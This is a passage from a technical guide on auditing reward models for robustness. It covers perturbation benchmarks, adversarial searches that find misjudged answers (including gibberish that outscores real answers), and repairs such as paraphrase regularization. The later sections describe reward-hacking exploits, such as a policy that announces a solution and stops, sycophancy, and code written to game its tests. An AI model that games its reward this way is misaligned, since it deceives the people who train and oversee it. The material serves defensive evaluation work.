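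The RewardBench test was also more sensitive because it used more pairs. An effect size of 0.099 was significant there, which requires at least 276 pairs by a normal approximation, while the RM-Bench chat subset has 129. More failures on one benchmark therefore don't necessarily mean its pairs are harder. A comparison of benchmarks should use equal numbers of pairs and report the starting confidence on each.

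### Reading the results for single models

The next table gives the effect sizes for four models on RM-Bench chat. A positive number means confidence fell, and significant drops are in bold.

| Change | Starling-RM-34B | SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks | −0.120 | 0.047 | −0.065 | 0.067 |
| Extra spaces | −0.135 | −0.067 | **0.247** | 0.143 |
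| Username | −0.002 | −0.163 | **0.509** | **0.188** |
| Web link | −0.088 | −0.117 | **0.530** | **0.255** |
| Typing errors | −0.040 | 0.067 | **0.385** | **0.271** |
| Longer answers | 0.094 | **0.774** | −0.202 | −0.382 |
| Longer, with Markdown | 0.093 | **0.906** | −0.112 | −0.489 |
| Synonyms | 0.008 | **0.266** | **0.376** | **0.449** |
| Translation | −0.074 | **0.458** | **0.741** | **0.549** |
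| Translation, longer, with Markdown | 0.019 | **0.696** | 0.047 | **0.171** |

SOLAR and OffsetBias have nearly opposite weaknesses. SOLAR, a DPO model, was robust to every change to the prompt but lost confidence under every change to the answers, most of all when they became longer. A DPO model's score adds up a contribution from every token, so in longer answers the other tokens may outweigh the few that make one answer wrong. This can't be the whole explanation, since tulu-2-dpo-13b has the same kind of score and showed no significant drop on the same lengthened answers. OffsetBias was insensitive to length but lost a lot of confidence when a meaningless username or link followed the question. This makes it a poor fit for a team whose users paste links, while SOLAR is a poor fit for one that expects long answers.

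Starling has the safest-looking results, with ten small effects and no significant drop, but these could come from either a robust model or a poor one whose confidence started near 0.50 and had little room to fall. An auditor can't tell which from the results tables, because they omit both accuracy and average confidence on the original pairs.

A reward model can pass one audit and still have significant drops in another. Tulu-2-dpo-13b had no significant drops on RM-Bench chat but had six out of ten on RewardBench chat. Starling passed both chat audits but had four significant drops on RM-Bench's harmless safety prompts and two on the harmful ones.

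The Skywork model's effect of −0.489 is a rise in confidence, so the one-sided test doesn't flag it, even though it is larger in magnitude than the model's significant drop under synonyms. On RewardBench, adding length and Markdown significantly lowered the model's confidence, with an effect of 0.434. The model clearly reacts to format, but whether its confidence rises or falls depends on the pairs.

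The tables also omit the average drops and their standard deviations, so a team that sets its margin in units of confidence has to rerun the test to apply that margin.

### A small effect that counts and a larger one that doesn't

An effect of 0.109 for the judge Qwen3-8B is reported as significant, but a larger effect of 0.192 for Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 on the same chat pairs is not. With equal numbers of pairs, the larger effect always has the smaller p-value, so the same significance threshold could not produce both results.

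The first verdict comes from the correction for multiple tests, because none of the Gemma model's results under other changes was much stronger. The correction makes significance easier to reach for a model with many clear drops, which is why 0.162 is significant for some models while 0.186 isn't for another.

The second verdict is much harder to explain. With 129 pairs, an effect of 0.109 has a p-value of about 0.11, which is too high to pass even without a correction. The effect could pass the group-aware procedure only if the weight for answer changes were below about a quarter, and Zang and colleagues don't publish the weights with their results.

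The table may also contain a mistake. For four of the five prompt changes, Qwen3-8B has the same effect size to three decimal places on RM-Bench and RewardBench, although the pairs are different. For another judge, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an effect of 0.024 on RewardBench is reported as significant at the 1% level, which would require more than 9,000 pairs. The paper doesn't settle the question, and the results for the generative judges need to be reproduced before anyone relies on them. The main finding holds without them, because 19 of the other 23 models had a significant drop under translation on RM-Bench chat.

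### Mathematics, code and safety

Each of the 26 models had a significant drop on at least one of RM-Bench's five subsets. The drops were far more common in some subjects than in others.

| RM-Bench subset | Pairs | Significant drops (out of 260 tests) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, harmless prompts | 157 | 113 |
| Chat | 129 | 107 |
| Safety, harmful prompts | 284 | 90 |
| Maths | 529 | 28 |
| Code | 228 | 16 |

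Zang and colleagues conclude that reward models are robust in objective subjects and brittle in subjective ones. Sample size doesn't explain the contrast, since the maths subset has the most pairs and so the best chance of revealing small effects. But Zang and colleagues' changes to prompts and answers are mild compared with the misleading comments that broke nearly every model on Wu and colleagues' Python pairs. Low starting confidence may also play a part.

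Three Skywork reward models built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 show why drops can be hard to interpret. The first version and its v0.2 update had no significant drops in maths or code, but the later V2 model had five in maths and four in code. Either V2 is more fragile, or it is better at judging maths and code and starts with higher confidence, which leaves more room for a drop. Its original accuracy on these pairs would help show which explanation is right.

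The results on the two safety subsets are easiest to interpret together. One subset has harmless prompts, where the correct response helps the user and the incorrect one refuses. The other has harmful prompts, where the refusal is correct. If a perturbation makes a reward model favour refusals in general, its confidence in the correct response will fall on harmless prompts and rise on harmful ones.

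FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 is one of several models that show this pattern. When a username followed the prompt, its confidence fell on harmless prompts (an effect of 0.871) and rose on harmful ones (−0.892). It had eight significant drops on harmless prompts and none on harmful ones. A team that tested only harmful prompts would call it perfectly robust, but a policy trained on it might learn to refuse reasonable requests that contain a stray username.

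InternLM2-1.8B shifted the other way. With quotation marks around the prompt, its confidence rose on harmless prompts (−0.595) and fell on harmful ones (0.543), as expected if the marks made it favour compliance. The drop was significant ten times out of ten on harmful prompts and never on harmless ones. Because the one-sided test detects only drops, it misses the rise on harmless prompts, so an auditor should also compare the signs across the two subsets.

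Testing only changes to the prompt takes less work because no answers need rewriting, but the results don't always carry over to changes in the answer. Zang and colleagues found that the rank correlation between models' sensitivity to the two kinds of change was 0.90 on harmful prompts, 0.70 on code and 0.65 on harmless prompts. It was only 0.47 on chat, so prompt tests are a poor substitute for answer tests for a general chatbot. On maths, the correlation was 0.38, which was not significant.

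### When the two audits disagree about a model

Five discriminative reward models appear in both audits, which allows a rough check of one against the other. The table compares the accuracy lost to keyboard typos in Wu and colleagues' audit with the effect of typing errors on RM-Bench chat in Zang and colleagues' audit.

| Reward model | Accuracy lost (points) | Effect on confidence |
|---|---|---|
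| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 17 | 0.174, not significant |
| GRM-Llama3-8B-rewardmodel-ft | 8 | 0.391, significant |
| internlm2-20b-reward | 7 | 0.260, significant |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 4 | 0.228, significant |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 0 | −0.063, not significant |

The last four models come in the same order in both columns, but the Gemma model does not fit this pattern. It lost the most accuracy of all ten models in the first audit, but in the second it was one of only four with no significant drop on chat. The same mismatch appears with rewording, where the Gemma model lost 15 points under paraphrasing, nearly as many as the 16 that Skywork's Llama model lost, but had an effect size of 0.026 under synonyms, compared with 0.435 for the Llama model.

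The audits use different pairs and change them to different degrees. Wu and colleagues put typing errors into the answers as well as the prompt, and the Gemma model may be unusually sensitive to errors in answers.

The scale of its scores could also contribute. If a model's score gaps are very wide, its confidence is almost always close to 0 or 1. Suppose that 20% of pairs flip from right to wrong and 5% flip the other way, each changing confidence by nearly 1. The average drop is 0.15, but the standard deviation is about 0.48, so the effect size is only 0.31. A model with the same average drop but a standard deviation of 0.25 would have an effect size of 0.60. Flips that would badly distort best-of-n selection can therefore produce a modest effect size.

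A team could not have judged this model reliably from either audit alone. An audit can report the changes in both accuracy and confidence without extra work, because both come from the same scores.

### Estimating what a reward model rewards

Perturbation tests cover only the features that the auditor thinks to change. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) instead used existing text to estimate the contributions of many features to a reward model's scores at once. The text came from 160,800 preference pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness that Anthropic had released. GPT-4 Turbo labelled each text for 19 features. Two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness, were the intended targets of training, and the researchers called the other 17 "spoiler" features.

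They then fitted a regression to the reward model's scores:

$$r(t) = \alpha_i + \sum_{\tau} \beta_\tau\, f_\tau(t) + \varepsilon.$$

Here $r(t)$ is the score of text $t$, and $f_\tau(t)$ is 1 if the text has feature $\tau$ and 0 if it doesn't. The term $\alpha_i$ accounts for what the two texts in pair $i$ share, including the prompt, and $\varepsilon$ is the remaining error. The coefficient $\beta_\tau$ estimates how many points the feature adds to the score when the other features stay the same.

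Revel and colleagues compared two small reward models from the open-source project OpenAssistant, one before and one after training on Anthropic's preference pairs. The coefficient for harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09, as intended, and the coefficient for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a bonus of 0.81 still gives an eloquent answer a 0.69 probability of being preferred to an otherwise equal plain one.

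The later model still disagreed with the human label on 26% of the pairs, but many of those labels are debatable. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs where both reward models did, but on only 34% of the pairs where neither did. Some of the reward model's apparent errors may therefore be due to noise in the data.

A coefficient doesn't prove that the feature causes the higher score. For example, eloquent answers may also be more accurate, and accuracy was not one of the two targets. GPT-4 Turbo's labels also contain errors. Not every spoiler is a fault, since the later model penalised breaches of privacy, which most developers would want.

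The regression is most useful for choosing what to perturb. If eloquence or a cheerful tone has a large coefficient, the auditor can rewrite one answer of each pair in that style and see whether the ranking changes. Revel and colleagues found that the reward model disagreed with the human labels more often after they rewrote texts to sound more positive, which is stronger evidence than the coefficient alone.

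### How old the tested models are

Wu and colleagues' ten models date from 2024 or earlier. The newest base model in Zang and colleagues' 2026 audit is Qwen3, from 2025. The two reward models in *SEAL* have only 435 million parameters each. All of these models are open, so the results provide little evidence about the reward models that large companies train for their own use. Neither perturbation suite tests for sycophancy, a preference for answers that agree with the user.

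Results for individual models will matter less as teams replace those models, and the differences between successive Skywork versions suggest that an older version's results can't be assumed to hold for a newer one. The findings are more useful for deciding what to test first. For chat, the first things to test are synonyms, translation and stray links. For code, they are comments that praise or condemn an answer. For safety, they are jailbreaks and any change that might shift the balance between helping and refusing.

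## Searching for failures that a fixed list misses

The reward model Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B can give a higher score to an answer that only repeats the user's question than to a typical real answer. Neither perturbation suite would have revealed this failure, because neither includes that kind of answer. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) found it in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* by training a language model to look for answers that the reward model misjudges.

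A list of templated and naturalistic perturbations tests only for the faults its writers suspected, and researchers keep finding new ones. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured biases in five strong reward models. They found the familiar problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence, but also biases towards the styles of particular language models and biases related to the order of the answers.

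A language model can extend the list by proposing other faults to test. *BiasScope* (2026) describes such a loop for language models that act as judges. The judge evaluates pairs that contain known biases and explains its verdicts. A second model reads the explanations of its mistakes and suggests further biases, and a validation step checks whether each one matters. *RewardExplainer* (2026) reports six candidate faults drawn from only 50 scored pairs, including a preference for prestigious-sounding language and for uncertainty expressed in numbers. An auditor can turn suspected faults like these into perturbations. But a language model can only suggest faults that it can describe, so other methods search directly for wrongly scored answers.

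### Answers on which two reward models disagree

A search for high scores alone would mostly return good answers, at least at first. Bukharin and colleagues' method, Adv-RM, therefore looks for answers that the target reward model scores highly and a second reward model scores very low. They rescale both models' scores to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then train a policy by reinforcement learning to maximise

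$$R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y) \qquad \text{whenever } R_1(x,y) > T(x).$$

Here $R_1$ is the target's score, $R_2$ is the second model's score, and $T(x)$ is the target's average score for the starting policy's answers to prompt $x$. Answers that the target scores below $T(x)$ get a large penalty. The weight $\lambda$ was between 8 and 12. With $\lambda = 10$, an answer that scores 0.5 on the target and −3 on the second model gets a reward of 30.5, while an answer that scores 2 on both gets −18.

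The researchers then keep only answers whose disagreement, $R_1 - \lambda R_2$, is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for the starting policy's answers. If disagreement is normally distributed, about 2.5% of the starting policy's answers also exceed this threshold, so exceeding it is a reason to examine an answer but doesn't prove an error. In a simulation where a larger reward model stood in for true quality, disagreement had almost no correlation with quality among the starting policy's answers (−0.05), but a strong negative correlation among the answers from the search (−0.70).

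To confirm the errors, Bukharin and colleagues paired each answer from the search with an ordinary one. A case counted as a success if the target reward model scored the answer from the search higher but an independent judge preferred the ordinary one. Four people judged 50 cases per method without knowing which method had produced them, and two language models judged a larger set, with each pair presented in both orders.

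| Target reward model | Confirmed by people | By DeepSeek-R1 | By Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% |

In the middle row, the Llama 405B judge confirmed less than a third as many cases as people did, possibly because it shares some blind spots with a reward model built on Llama. An auditor who relied on that judge alone would have greatly underestimated the problem, so people should check at least a sample of the cases.

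The faults differed between models. The 70-billion-parameter model could give high scores to long answers with nonsense in the middle, and the 340-billion-parameter model could give them to answers without punctuation. Answers that exposed a fault in one model rarely did so in another, so a team can't simply reuse the results of a search on a different model.

Adv-RM misses any fault that both reward models share. If both favour answers that agree with the user, a flattering but wrong answer scores highly on both, earns a negative reward in the search, and disappears from the results. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) argue that plausible-looking exploits commonly score highly on both models, because reward models often learn the same biases from the same data. A second model trained by another team on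 different data is a better choice than one that differs only in its random seed, though it can still share the more widespread biases.

### Steering an answer towards the wrong score

*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) presents REFORM, which builds misjudged answers one token at a time without a second reward model. To find good answers with low scores, REFORM takes the five most likely next tokens from a policy trained on the desired preferences and picks one that lowers the reward model's score, giving some weight to how natural the token is. To find bad answers with high scores, it takes candidate tokens from a policy trained on reversed preferences and favours those that raise the score.

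The published formula for the low-scoring case seems to have a sign error. It minimises the score plus a multiple of the token's log-probability, which would favour unnatural tokens. Subtracting the second term instead would correct this.

Pathmanathan and Huang count an answer as a real failure only if it is clearly good or clearly bad and the reward model's score contradicts this. They tested reward models for safety questions, so they used Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 to check the first condition by rating whether the new answer was about as harmful as the original. To meet the second condition, a new version of the chosen answer had to score below the rejected one, or a new version of the rejected answer had to score above the chosen one.

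On this test, REFORM was more effective at finding good answers that the reward model misjudged than random edits or prompting a language model to vary named attributes. For bad answers, it did no better than those simpler methods. Allowing ten or more candidate tokens instead of five uncovered more bad answers with high scores, but made the text less readable.

An auditor who uses this success rate should count only pairs that the reward model ranked correctly before the search. The current formula counts every pair in which the new version of the chosen answer scores below the rejected one. The reward models ranked only 63% and 69% of the original test pairs correctly on the two datasets, so leaving every answer unchanged would already give success rates of 37% and 31%.

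The harmfulness check is also relative to the original answer. In one published example, both original answers help a user plan a cyberattack on a bank, so a new version of the "good" answer could be exactly as harmful as the original and still be a bad answer.

### Answers outside ordinary language

Bukharin's and Pathmanathan's searches produce mostly readable text. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) allow the search to produce unreadable text. Their policy writes an answer, a fixed substitution replaces its tokens with different ones, and the reward model scores the resulting gibberish. Reinforcement learning then updates the policy to raise that score. The search needs access only to the reward model's scores.

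Two versions of the attack, each using a different substitution, targeted Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the top model in the original RewardBench 2 evaluation. On 100 test prompts with eight answers each, the gibberish averaged 33.6 points with one substitution and 43.8 with the other, while GPT-5's answers averaged 17.5. The gibberish outscored the GPT-5 answer to the same prompt 97.6% and 100% of the time, respectively. On a related reward model built on Qwen3, it did so 98% and 93% of the time.

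The errors are easy to confirm because the published examples clearly don't answer the question. The high scores came from patterns that the training found, not from the reward model rewarding strange text in general, since sequences of random tokens averaged −3.4 and never outscored GPT-5's answers.

The same Skywork model lost a moderate amount of confidence under synonyms and translation in Zang and colleagues' audit. Nothing in those results suggested that it would score gibberish 26 points above a good answer. With that gap, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the good answer a practically zero probability of being preferred.

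### Testing scores for reasoning steps in tiers

A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of the answer as a whole. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested three such models for mathematics under increasing pressure. They first applied fixed edits, then searched for token sequences that raise the score of flawed solutions, and finally trained a policy on the reward model's scores.

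In the first tier, harmless edits should leave the score unchanged and harmful ones should lower it. The table shows the average changes for two of the models, whose scores range from 0 to 1.

| Edit | Should the score fall? | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the steps | no | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Add redundant words | no | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Shorten the wording | no | −0.01 | −0.04 |
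| Reorder a step internally | no | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Swap in an unrelated question | yes | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Change the numbers in the question | yes | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Insert a false assumption | yes | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Remove the question | yes | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Both models would pass an audit with only harmless edits. With harmful edits, the Skywork model often fails to penalise a false assumption, and the Qwen model's score hardly changes when the question is missing. The results for unrelated questions are less clear. Tiwari and colleagues write that Skywork reliably penalises the mismatch and Qwen largely fails to, but the average scores they report fall more for Qwen.

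GPT-4o made the edits and checked them, and the researchers then inspected pairs whose score had changed by more than 0.5. Because they didn't choose these pairs at random, the review may have made the models look more stable under harmless edits than they are.

The second tier used the reward model's gradients, which show how a small change in the input would affect the score. The researchers optimised up to 100 tokens to add to eight flawed solutions, then tried the same tokens on eight others. For the smallest Skywork model, the average score on the new solutions rose from 0.31 to 0.92. The larger Skywork model's score rose from 0.32 to at most 0.39. The added tokens lowered Qwen's scores on the original eight solutions, and Tiwari and colleagues describe the model as resisting the attack entirely.

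The third tier contradicts that description. A small policy trained on Qwen's scores reached the maximum score within 100 steps while solving none of the problems. It had learned to write a single sentence announcing a step-by-step solution and then stop. Qwen gives each answer the score of its worst step, so an answer with no mathematics has nothing to mark down. The token search could not find this exploit because it only added text to existing solutions.

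Training a policy on the smallest Skywork model's scores raised the policy's own score from about 0.1 to over 0.8, but its accuracy never exceeded 3–4%, or about one problem in a set of 30. The problems come from a hard mathematics competition, so a policy this small may have been unable to solve them whatever reward it was trained on. Stronger evidence comes from rephrasing the trained policy's solutions to new problems, which lowered their average score from 0.64 to 0.47. The untrained policy had scored 0.25, so about 43% of the gain from training depended on wording. A reward model can therefore pass a rephrasing test on ordinary solutions and fail the same kind of test on solutions that a policy has optimised for it, although Tiwari and colleagues ran the two tests on different sizes of the Skywork model.

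### Training a detector alongside the search

Beigi and colleagues train two models against each other. The attacker, which they call the Hacker, is a policy that tries to get high scores from a fixed reward model without looking suspicious. The detector, which they call the Auditor, is a small network that takes the reward model's internal representation of an answer and estimates the probability that the answer is genuinely good. The attacker maximises

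$$R(x,y) + 0.5\,\log A(x,y) - 0.1\,\mathrm{KL},$$

where $A$ is the detector's estimate and the last term is the drift penalty, which keeps the attacker's answers close to ordinary language. As the detector improves, the attacker has to find less obvious exploits.

The detector needs examples of exploits, but a high-scoring answer isn't necessarily an exploit. Beigi and colleagues therefore calculate $(1-C)\,G$ for each answer. $G$ is the amount by which the answer outscores the chosen one, divided by the original gap between the chosen and rejected answers' scores. $C$ measures how closely the direction from the rejected answer to this answer matches the direction from the rejected answer to the chosen one in the reward model's internal representation. An answer with $G = 2$ gets 1.8 if $C$ is 0.1, which makes it suspicious, but only 0.2 if $C$ is 0.9. This rule could mislabel a good but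 unusual answer as an exploit. The detector performed about equally well when the researchers labeled exploits with task-specific checks instead.

They tested the method on sycophancy, excessive length and code written to exploit its tests. On average, the detector ranked a genuine answer above an exploit 82% of the time. For 500 high-scoring genuine answers and 500 high-scoring exploits, the reward model's average scores were 0.91 and 0.89, while the detector's were 0.89 and 0.21. However, the genuine answers came from the preference dataset and the exploits from a trained policy, so the detector's scores may partly reflect the source of the text.

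Exploits also spread between tasks. An attacker trained only to game code tests gave sycophantic answers 59% of the time, up from 36% before training. Detectors trained on sycophancy and on excessive length each worked fairly well on the other exploit, but neither was much better than chance on code. A team that finds one exploit should therefore test for others in different subjects and not expect one detector to catch them all.

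Beigi and colleagues' method can find faults that Adv-RM misses, because it doesn't depend on two reward models disagreeing. But it requires access to the reward model's internals, and they say it may miss exploits that resemble good answers in the internal representation.

### Do unnatural failures matter?

Pathmanathan and Huang argue that a fault matters little in training if the starting policy never produces the text that triggers it. For best-of-n sampling, this follows almost directly from probability, since an answer with a one-in-a-million probability has at most a 16-in-a-million chance of appearing among 16 samples, however high the reward model would score it.

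The drift penalty also gives some protection in policy training. With $\beta$ at 0.05, a gain of 26 points offsets a penalty of about 526 before scaling by $\beta$, or 0.26 per token over the 2,048 tokens that Zhang and colleagues allowed. A given piece of gibberish would need an average probability of roughly 77% per token under the starting model for its reward to outweigh the penalty, and only very repetitive text comes close to that. Zhang and colleagues applied no drift penalty, and their substitution made gibberish easy for the policy to reach. With one of the substitutions, the gibberish also scored below GPT-5's answers until it was almost at full length, so a policy would have had little reward to lead it there gradually.

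Bukharin and colleagues provide some evidence that ordinary training rarely exposes such faults. They trained a policy for three times as long as was best for quality, and it produced mostly decent answers with minor quirks such as too much formatting. In their simulation, less than 3% of its answers met a strict definition of failure, compared with over 90% for Adv-RM.

But optimization can produce text that users don't write. The policy trained on Qwen's scores with a standard algorithm found an exploit in ordinary language that no user would think of. Some teams also train without a drift penalty, as Yin and colleagues did, so nothing ties the policy to the starting model and keeps it from producing strange text. And if a team uses the reward model to rank or filter text from outside, an attacker can submit gibberish directly.

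The auditor can largely judge how much each failure matters by calculating how likely the starting policy is to produce each answer the search found. Readable failures, such as flattery or empty promises of a solution, should count heavily in the decision whether to train. Gibberish matters less if the team uses a drift penalty and can filter out unreadable answers, but the auditor should still report it because the team may later change either safeguard.

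### Reporting a search

Finding no failures means little without a description of the search. In Bukharin and colleagues' simulation, a synonym-replacement attack with at least 50 attempts per prompt found no strict failures, while Adv-RM found one for every test prompt. An auditor who had tried only synonyms would have called the reward model robust. Auditors should therefore report the search budget and the access the search required alongside the result.

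| Search | Access to the target reward model | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Adv-RM | scores (plus a second reward model) | about 192 GPU-hours of training; 4 answers per test prompt |
| REFORM | scores of partial answers | 5 candidate tokens at each position; one round per test example |
| Gibberish search | scores | 10,000 training prompts; 512 answers per update; 8 answers per test prompt |
| Token search in *Reward Under Attack* | gradients | 8 solutions; up to 100 tokens; 1,000 iterations; one random seed |
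| Adversarial Reward Auditing | scores and internal representations | about 72 hours on eight GPUs; three random seeds |

The report should also state the starting policy, the prompts, the drift penalty, and how many answers the reward model scored. It should give the number of suspicious answers, how many of them were confirmed by people or independent models, and who those judges were. Success per answer and success per prompt can differ, since a search with more attempts per prompt has more chances to succeed. A search looks for the worst cases, so its success rate doesn't estimate how often the reward model fails in use. The auditor therefore shouldn't average it with the confidence drops from the perturbation tests.

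The auditor can make an empty result more informative by planting a known fault, for example by adding 3 points to the score of any answer that mentions a particular uncommon word, and then running the same search. If the search doesn't find the bonus, then finding nothing in the unmodified reward model is weak evidence of robustness. If it does find the bonus, the auditor has shown that the search can find faults of that kind. Tiwari and colleagues' token search worked very well on one reward model but missed the exploit in another, so planting several different faults is worthwhile, including one that rewards leaving something out.

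## Repairing a reward model and auditing it again

A team whose reward model fails an audit can restrict its use, replace it, retrain it or correct its scores. The team can fix some faults without changing the model. If a link or username after the question changes the scores, a short script can delete it before scoring, while the policy still gets the full prompt. Editing answers before scoring is riskier. A script that strips Markdown removes any bonus for it, but the reward model then can't penalise a policy that starts putting every sentence in bold.

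A replacement reward model needs its own audit. It should also be well matched to the policy, as Malik and colleagues showed in their training runs. If no candidate passes, the team has to retrain a reward model or correct its scores.

### Training on paraphrases

Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to give an answer and its paraphrase similar scores. They used HelpSteer2, a set of open-ended conversations with human ratings, and had Llama-3-70B-Instruct paraphrase every answer. Training then minimised

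$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y)-s)^2 + \alpha\,(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y))^2\big],$$

where $s$ is the human rating, $\tilde y$ is the paraphrase of $y$, and $\alpha$ is 10. They compared this paraphrase regularization with plain data augmentation, which treats the paraphrase as one more training example with the same rating:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y)-s)^2 + (r(x,\tilde y)-s)^2\big].$$

Suppose an answer has a rating of 3.0, and the model scores the answer 3.0 and its paraphrase 2.6. The regularized loss is 1.6, ten times the 0.16 under augmentation. If the model instead scores both versions 2.8, the regularized loss is 0.04. Regularization therefore penalizes a difference between the two scores far more than a small error in both.

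The table compares the three training methods on subsets of RewardBench. The "Chat Hard" subset contains conversations in which the better answer is harder to identify.

| Subset | Training | Accuracy on original pairs | Accuracy on altered pairs | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | standard | 93.6% | 78.3% | 15.3 |
| | augmented | 93.0% | 80.8% | 12.2 |
| | regularized | 90.5% | 82.6% | 7.9 |
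| Chat Hard | standard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 16.6 |
| | augmented | 67.5% | 54.6% | 12.9 |
| | regularized | 66.4% | 57.7% | 8.7 |
| Safety | standard | 84.6% | 75.3% | 9.2 |
| | augmented | 79.8% | 72.6% | 7.2 |
| | regularized | 78.9% | 73.1% | 5.8 |
| Reasoning | standard | 86.6% | 65.9% | 20.7 |
| | augmented | 85.2% | 67.0% | 18.2 |
| | regularized | 84.9% | 69.1% | 15.8 |

Regularization nearly halved the drop on Chat Hard, but more than half of that improvement came from a 4.2-point fall in accuracy on the original pairs. Accuracy on the altered pairs rose by 3.6 points. On Safety, the regularized model had a smaller drop than the standard one but was less accurate on both the original and the altered pairs. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because HelpSteer2 has no explicit safety examples.

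The benefit spread to changes that the training data didn't contain. The average drop on Chat Hard, excluding paraphrases, fell from 17.1 to 8.9 points. A larger $\alpha$ also made the model more robust when the chosen answer came before the prompt with an instruction to ignore it, a change that has little in common with paraphrasing. Oddly, the drop under paraphrasing barely changed on Chat Hard, from 6.6 to 6.4 points. Part of that drop may come from wrong labels, which repairing the model can't fix.

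To see whether the repair improved a policy's answers, Wu and colleagues used each reward model to pick the best of 64 answers, and also trained the policy on answers picked this way. Llama-3-70B-Instruct judged the regularized model's results better than the standard model's in every setting, with a win rate of up to 59%, and this held when they controlled for length. But Llama-3-70B-Instruct had also written the training paraphrases, so it may share some preferences with the repaired reward model, and human judges would provide stronger evidence.

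### Teaching the model what should matter

Training on paraphrases teaches a reward model which changes to ignore, but a model that learns to ignore too much will fail a sensitivity test. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, Crome, that also teaches the model which changes should affect the score.

A language model first lists the attributes that determine quality, such as factual accuracy and relevance. It then rewrites an answer to make it better or worse in one attribute, changing as little else as possible. In the egg example, it could change "six minutes" to "sixteen", and the original and the damaged version would form a new preference pair.

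Crome trains the reward model to ignore irrelevant features by putting two answers under an unrelated question and labeling them a tie. If the question is about the capital of Peru, both egg answers are useless, so training pushes the preference confidence towards 0.50. Any remaining preference probably comes from something like length or formatting, and training reduces it. The developers don't need to name these features in advance. Crome then keeps only the new pairs that a reward model trained on the original data judges incorrectly or with low confidence.

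Srivastava and colleagues report that Crome raised average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4%, with gains of 13.2% on safety and 7.2% on reasoning. It was also more robust than the baselines on reWordBench. Some tie labels may be wrong, since an insulting answer is worse than a polite one whatever the question. The large gain on safety suggests that any such errors did little harm, but an auditor should still check that the repaired model penalises harmful text.

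Changing a reward model's architecture is another way to repair it without naming the irrelevant features. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) splits the model's internal representation of an answer into two parts and computes the score from only one. An extra network predicts human preferences from the unused part, and training adjusts the representation to make those predictions fail.

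The part that determines the score could still contain information about length. If people preferred longer answers in the training data, length helps predict their labels, so training encourages the model to keep that information there. Penalizing the amount of information in that part counteracts this, and Yang and colleagues report that their model was less sensitive to length and sycophancy.

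Developers can't separate quality from bias in preference labels without further assumptions. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, prove that the two can be separated under certain conditions if developers can measure the bias, or if no bias is common to all the labellers. If every labeller favours long answers, developers can't tell from the labels whether length is a bias or a real aspect of quality.

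### Correcting the scores of a finished model

When the team knows which feature distorts the scores, it may be able to remove that feature's influence without retraining. Fein and colleagues did this for length by collecting short and long correct answers to the same maths questions. They recorded the reward model's internal representation of each answer, a list of numbers $h$, and subtracted the average for short answers from the average for long ones. Scaled to length 1, the result is a direction $p$ that represents verbosity. The correction removes this direction from every new answer's representation:

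$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p\cdot h)\,p.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the strength of the correction, and a value of 1 removes the direction completely. If the scoring layer computes a weighted sum $w \cdot h$, the corrected score is

$$r' = r - \alpha\,(p\cdot h)(w\cdot p).$$

Suppose an answer measures 3 along the verbosity direction and the scoring layer gives that direction a weight of 0.5. At full strength, the correction lowers the answer's score by 1.5 points. If the weight is −0.5, the correction raises the score by 1.5 points, so the same method can correct a bonus or a penalty for length.

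Fein and colleagues tested five reward models, four of them recent and one an older model based on DeBERTa.

| Bias | Before correction | Effect of a linear correction |
|---|---|---|
| Length | The older model favoured long answers, while several newer ones penalised them | Narrowed the gap |
| Expressions of doubt | Accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure" | Reduced the penalty in all five models |
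| Position of the answer | Results varied by 2% to 28% with the position | Reduced the variation in three models |
| Agreement with the user | Models favoured a wrong answer suggested by the user on 24% to 63% of questions they otherwise got right | Caused trade-offs, such as less agreement with correct users |
| Style of particular language models | Weak correlations with the score, about 0.1 on average and up to 0.4 for single models | Classed as too complex for a linear correction |

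The penalty for length in the newer models appears to result from an earlier repair. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and some of the models then favoured a short wrong answer over a long correct one.

Sycophancy is hard to correct this way because agreeing with the user is often right. A direction that represents agreement also carries information about correctness, so removing the direction removes some of that information too. Crome-style pairs might work better because the same user suggestion could appear with a correct answer in one pair and a wrong answer in another, but this has not been tested.

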